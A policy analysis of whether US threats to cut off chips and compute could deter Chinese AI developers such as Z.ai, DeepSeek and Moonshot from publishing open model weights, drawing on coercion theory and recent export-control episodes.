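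One of his examples is a threat to cut off supplies. In 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the French gave in. They had no other source of supplies, and they knew exactly what they had to do to get them back. A Chinese AI developer can replace part of its lost compute, and nobody has told it what it must do to keep the rest.

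Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, from compellence, which makes someone act. The promise not to punish compliance is easier to believe in deterrence, because each day the other side holds back and nothing happens to it confirms the promise. Compellence is harder, partly because giving way is visible and looks like surrender. Stopping a release has elements of both. The developer only has to refrain from uploading a file, as in deterrence, but Chinese developers already publish new weights regularly, and Schelling noted that stopping something the other side already does has some of the character of compellence. A developer that has announced a release date would also have to back down in public. A government would therefore do better to make its threat privately, before the developer announces anything.

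American threats succeeded only 18 to 31 per cent of the time in counts cited by *When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly, 2025). Pauly argues that targets often defy threats they believe, because they expect punishment whatever they do. The usual explanations are that the target thought the threat was a bluff or could bear the pain. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a government takes to make its threat believable also make it harder to believe that the government will hold back if the target complies.

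A target may expect punishment even if it complies, because the government has attached several demands to the same penalty. South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they thought sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. A target may also fear that someone else will punish it after it concedes, or worry that conceding will reveal misconduct the government didn't know about.

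Chinese developers have all of these worries. US officials have objected to their military ties, their chips and their use of American models' answers, and have raised the Entity List as a response to each. Commerce, the Treasury and Congress can all act against them. A developer that let American inspectors examine how it trained a model might also reveal that it used smuggled chips.

A little arithmetic shows how unrelated complaints dilute a threat. Suppose a developer faces two complaints that have nothing to do with publishing, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of leading to a cut-off. If it keeps its weights private, its chance of a cut-off is

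1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent

The government now adds a threat to cut it off for publishing, which the developer thinks has a 50 per cent chance of being real. If it publishes, its chance of a cut-off is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 68 per cent

Publishing raises the risk by 32 percentage points, although the threat alone would have raised it by 50.

The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 was about as severe as a supply cut-off can be, but it offered no believable way out, and it failed. The United States provided about 80 per cent of Japan's oil. According to Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, President Roosevelt deliberately kept Tokyo uncertain about oil policy and added new conditions when Japanese negotiators offered concessions. Japan's leaders decided that nothing they did would end the embargo, and they chose war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion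 can fully explain that choice, and a chip company has milder options than war.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes the problem worse. A strong state can easily carry out its threats, but it can just as easily punish a target that has complied, or make another demand. They tested this by asking a representative sample of Americans how they would respond to an imaginary dispute with China. Respondents were more willing to give way when both China's threat and its promise were believable. Making China stronger in the scenario made its threats more credible and its promises less so, while a record of past restraint made its promises more credible. This is modest evidence about AI companies, because ordinary citizens reading a scenario may not react like managers with a business at stake.

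The history of American chip controls would not reassure those managers. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States tightened, loosened and then tightened again its limits on the chips Chinese developers could get, and none of these changes depended on what a developer had published.

A ban on publishing weights is easier to verify than a ban on nuclear weapons because anyone can see whether a developer has put its weights online. The US government can check compliance without inspecting the developer's data centres or learning where its chips came from. Theft is the main complication, because if somebody stole the weights and posted them, the developer would have to persuade Washington that it had not arranged the leak.

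### Z.ai: a penalty with no way out

On 15 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was adding 11 entities in China to the Entity List. Ten were added for advancing China's military modernization through AI research, according to *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The Federal Register notice shows that these were Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, and nine related companies. BIS named the subsidiaries individually, so the listing reached much of the group without the later 50 per cent rule.

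Z.ai responded the same day in a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs (2025). The company called the decision baseless and claimed that the listing would not materially affect its business, because it had all the core technology for building large models. A company in that position has to reassure its customers and investors, so the statement is weak evidence about the damage, and Z.ai's next actions are more informative.

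Before the listing, Z.ai released the weights of smaller models but only sold access to its flagship, GLM-4-Plus. Afterwards it began to release the weights of its best models too.

| Date | Main Z.ai releases after the listing | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GLM-4-32B | Open |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Open |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Open |
| December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Open |
| January 2026 | GLM-Image | Open |
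| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Open |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Open |

Z.ai became more open after BIS listed it, but the listing probably wasn't the main cause. A more likely cause is the success of DeepSeek's R1, which was released five days after BIS announced the listing. Z.ai could also still rent chips abroad, so it was far from fully cut off.

The case also doesn't show that a threat would have failed, because BIS never made the penalty depend on these releases. Once Z.ai was on the list, publishing another model brought no further penalty. Pauly draws a comparison with criminal law, where the death penalty, even if it deters a first murder, can hardly deter a second because the killer already faces the worst punishment.

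The United States could try to regain some influence over Z.ai by offering to remove it from the list if it stopped publishing its most capable models. Pauly cites research finding that attacks on civilians by armed groups fell substantially after the International Criminal Court indicted people linked to the groups, but returned to their earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. If companies behave similarly, the United States would have to remove Z.ai from the list fairly soon after it stopped publishing those models. That would be awkward, because every agency on the committee would have to agree to drop a listing imposed over military research in return for a change in publishing policy, while the research presumably continued.

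### DeepSeek: a listing approved and then shelved

A committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, which normally leads to a listing, but the administration shelved it to avoid friction with Beijing. Stan recounts that the decision became public only in June 2026, when Reuters reported it.

In some ways this was close to an ideal threat. With the vote already taken, BIS could have published the entry soon after a release, and DeepSeek still had access to compute that the United States could take away. But the decision was secret, so DeepSeek couldn't respond to it. DeepSeek published its V4 models in April 2026, after the approval and about two months before the decision became public.

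American officials had been publicly accusing DeepSeek since 2025, so its managers must have considered that it might be listed. In June they learned why it hadn't been. The state of relations between Washington and Beijing had protected the company, and keeping its weights private could do little to change those relations. DeepSeek evidently hadn't given up publishing, since it reportedly got Beijing's permission for open releases in October.

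This history does not show how DeepSeek would have responded to a clear offer, such as a private message that officials would hold back the listing as long as it did not publish a model that had failed a particular safety test. Such a message would be hard to believe. The officials sending it would be promising to overlook alleged help to the Chinese military, and members of Congress who learned of the arrangement would have good reason to attack it. A later administration could also publish the listing anyway. Pauly's remedy is for the coercer to show that it controls the others who might punish the target. The Obama administration did this before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran by getting legislation that limited Congress's ability to interfere with sanctions relief. An administration is unlikely to make that kind of political effort for a promise to one Chinese company.

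### Moonshot: eleven days from announcement to release

The Kimi K3 episode is the closest the United States has come to threatening a developer before an announced release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 and makes it available as a service |
| 20 July | Axios reports that the administration is considering a ban on Chinese open models; officials later distance themselves from the report |
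| 21 July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions if Chinese developers have stolen American technology |
| 22 July | White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distillation and of using banned chips |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights, on the date it had promised |

Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign companies "because of this theft" (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He also wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", Uren reported on 24 July.

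Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. He also said the banned chips were Nvidia GB300s, which Moonshot had obtained "likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (2026).

Moonshot denied the distillation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Anthropic's Fable 5, the model Moonshot had supposedly copied, came out too late to have influenced K3 much, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would gain from the accusation. Both men were addressing how much distillation would have helped, so their doubts don't settle whether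 Moonshot did it.

The threats gave Moonshot almost no reason to withhold K3's weights. Neither Bessent nor Kratsios publicly offered to spare the company if it did. They accused it of past conduct, and withholding the weights would not have undone the alleged distillation or returned the chips. It might even have looked like an admission of guilt. Bessent's remark about supporting open source also suggested that an honest developer could publish freely.

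The prospect of sanctions could have given Moonshot a reason to hurry. Schelling observed that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more incentive to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. A developer that expects sanctions within weeks may want to distribute its model as widely as possible before they arrive. But Moonshot kept to its announced release date, so there is no sign that it rushed.

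The administration didn't impose the punishment either. Uren had said it "seems certain" that it would list some Chinese technology companies, but by mid-October it had listed none over distillation. Bot Mutiny names the seven companies that BIS added in November, and none of them is a model developer. The next developer that hears similar talk will probably take it less seriously.

Z.ai had been on the Entity List for 18 months and iFlytek since 2019, so SiliconANGLE was wrong to report that sanctions would be the first US measure aimed directly at Chinese model makers. The mistake matters because Z.ai's record was Moonshot's best evidence of what a listing would mean. Z.ai had stayed in business and published one model after another.

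Moonshot later lost compute, but not for publishing K3. It dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week BIS announced its November rule on rented computing, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At about $3 per chip per hour, the price in Tencent's Osaka contract, $150 million would rent about 1,900 B200s for three years.

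Nobody made a properly conditional threat, so the episode can't show that one would have failed, but it does suggest when one might be practical. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and NIST, an American standards agency, has since done a preliminary analysis of the model. If developers generally launch the service first, a government could use that interval to test a model and warn its maker. Eleven days would be very tight for a listing, so officials would need to agree on the test and the penalty beforehand.

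### Why a developer might doubt that the penalty will come

China's commerce ministry has threatened to take "all measures necessary" in response to any penalty. It made the threat in its first direct reply to the accusations, where it also rejected the distillation charge and argued that American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

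China has already retaliated against a milder measure than cutting off chips. On 22 June 2026 it added ten American companies to its export control list, including L3Harris Maritime Services and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Chinese exporters may no longer supply the ten with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and companies in other countries may not pass on Chinese-made ones. A ministry spokesperson described this as a response to the expansion of an American list of Chinese military companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The American list seems to have been the Pentagon's, which does not cut off chips. China would probably respond at least as strongly if Washington used a listing to cut off chips to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

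The trade truce has made officials cautious even before any retaliation. Koren and Spicher found that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. Between October 2025 and 26 June 2026 it added none, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions. They attribute the change to the truce, after which Commerce paused export control actions affecting China.

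BIS restricted rented computing for every Chinese developer in November 2026 despite the pause. This is about the worst combination for a conditional threat, because developers that release their weights have less reason to fear an individual penalty, and those that keep their models closed lose compute anyway.

American companies also oppose curbs on Chinese models. According to Just Security, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Many of the signatories build products on these models because they are cheap and run on the user's own hardware. After a chip cut-off, these companies could keep using the models they have already downloaded, but the supply of new ones could slow or end. China's commerce ministry cited the opposition of American start-ups in its reply.

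Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a general ban on open weights but wants policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the administration claimed that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. With pressure in both directions, a Chinese developer would have trouble predicting which side will win.

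It would have even more trouble working out which models the United States considers too dangerous to publish. The administration runs a voluntary safety review for frontier models, but the review apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Policy Press. The government has therefore given developers no public test for whether a model would bring a penalty.

### Punishing fraud instead of openness

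Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the United States should sanction Chinese laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale to extract American technology, but should not penalize open weights or ordinary distillation.

He argues that every AI laboratory uses distillation, often on its own models. He says a ban would be unenforceable, because any paying customer can collect a model's answers and use them as training data. He adds that if American companies somehow made their models impossible to distil, this would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other developer.

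Fedasiuk also thinks that Washington exaggerates how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. He says distillation helps them get a model to start reasoning, but he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model improves by trial and error. He credits Moonshot with developing its own methods for making groups of AI agents work together. In his view, stopping the extraction of American technology would slow Chinese progress without ending it. His objection is to systematic and covert fraud, which he believes existing law is enough to punish.

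This is a good way to keep the demands separate. A developer would know that it could publish its weights and distil its own models without penalty, but would lose access if it deceived American companies on a large scale. Pauly found that coercion works better when each demand has its own penalty, which the government can lift separately. The Obama administration did this with Iran by separating nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

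But Fedasiuk's rule would give the wrong assurance for a government that wants to stop a release, because a developer that had trained a very dangerous model honestly could publish it without fear of a penalty. The rule also wouldn't address a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which doesn't depend on whether its maker cheated. This isn't an error in Fedasiuk's argument, since his purpose is to protect American technology rather than to stop releases.

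Proving fraud would be difficult too. In Moonshot's case the evidence is disputed, and American companies hold most of it. Just Security says it is an abuse to use national security powers to protect a company's intellectual property. It proposes taking such complaints to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the American market after hearing evidence. That process would be slower, but developers could more easily believe that the outcome depended on what they had done.

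A government could use Fedasiuk's distinction and still try to deter some releases by reserving sanctions for proven fraud and using chip licences for dangerous publication, with a separate test for each. A developer accused of distillation would then still have access to licensed chips, which it could lose by publishing. Officials would have to keep the two penalties separate, whichever complaint was in the news. They failed to do so in July 2026.

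### Agreeing in advance to withhold chips

Several countries that make chips or host data centres could also agree, before any particular model exists, to cut off any developer that publishes a model above a set level of danger. The developer would then have fewer alternative suppliers. It might also take the penalty more seriously, since no single government would have to decide in the middle of a trade dispute whether to act.

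Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, in which an international body would certify that a country's regulation of AI met agreed standards. Member states could then refuse to export specialized chips to uncertified countries and refuse to import goods made with AI from them. Certification gives governments a clear condition, but it applies to whole countries. A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose access to these chips along with a reckless one, unless members added exceptions for individual companies.

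The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a much stricter draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, and would track AI chips to verify that members complied. Such a system could quickly show where a developer was getting its compute. But the limits apply to training rather than release, so a company could not keep its chips for a forbidden training run by promising to keep the weights private.

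An agreement on publication would need a test that both sides accepted. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency, which China could help set up, to make safety assessments that all governments would respect. A fixed pass mark would also guard against what Schelling called salami tactics. His example was a child who is told not to go in the water, dips his feet in, and then gradually wades deeper. A developer might publish a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, so that no single release seemed worth a crisis.

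Such a test would make the penalty more predictable, but the developer also needs to know that it will keep its chips if it complies. Take the hypothetical Chinese developer that rents 15,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and sees an 80 per cent chance of losing them whatever it does. Suppose an agreement raises that chance to 95 per cent if it publishes a forbidden model and changes nothing else. The threat then puts

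(0.95 − 0.80) × 15,000 = 2,250 H100-equivalents

at stake. Now suppose the agreement also guarantees access to developers that comply, and they believe it enough to put their risk at 20 per cent:

(0.95 − 0.20) × 15,000 = 11,250 H100-equivalents

Most of the gain comes from guaranteeing compliant developers access to computing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could promise compliant developers a fixed amount of rented computing or a yearly quota of chips.

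The United States would find that promise hard to make to Chinese companies. BIS restricts their compute because it fears that their models will help China's military, and it would still fear this if they stopped publishing weights. The United States might accept a small quota, particularly of older chips or rented ones that it could still cut off. But a smaller quota would also give a developer less to lose by breaking the rules.

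Much of the rest would depend on whether China joined. If it did, it could order its own developers not to release weights, and withholding chips would matter mainly for developers in other countries. If it stayed out, the members could still block access to rented computing in places such as Europe, where Moonshot has been looking for capacity. But Huawei would keep selling chips in China, and Chinese developers would have no guarantee to lose.
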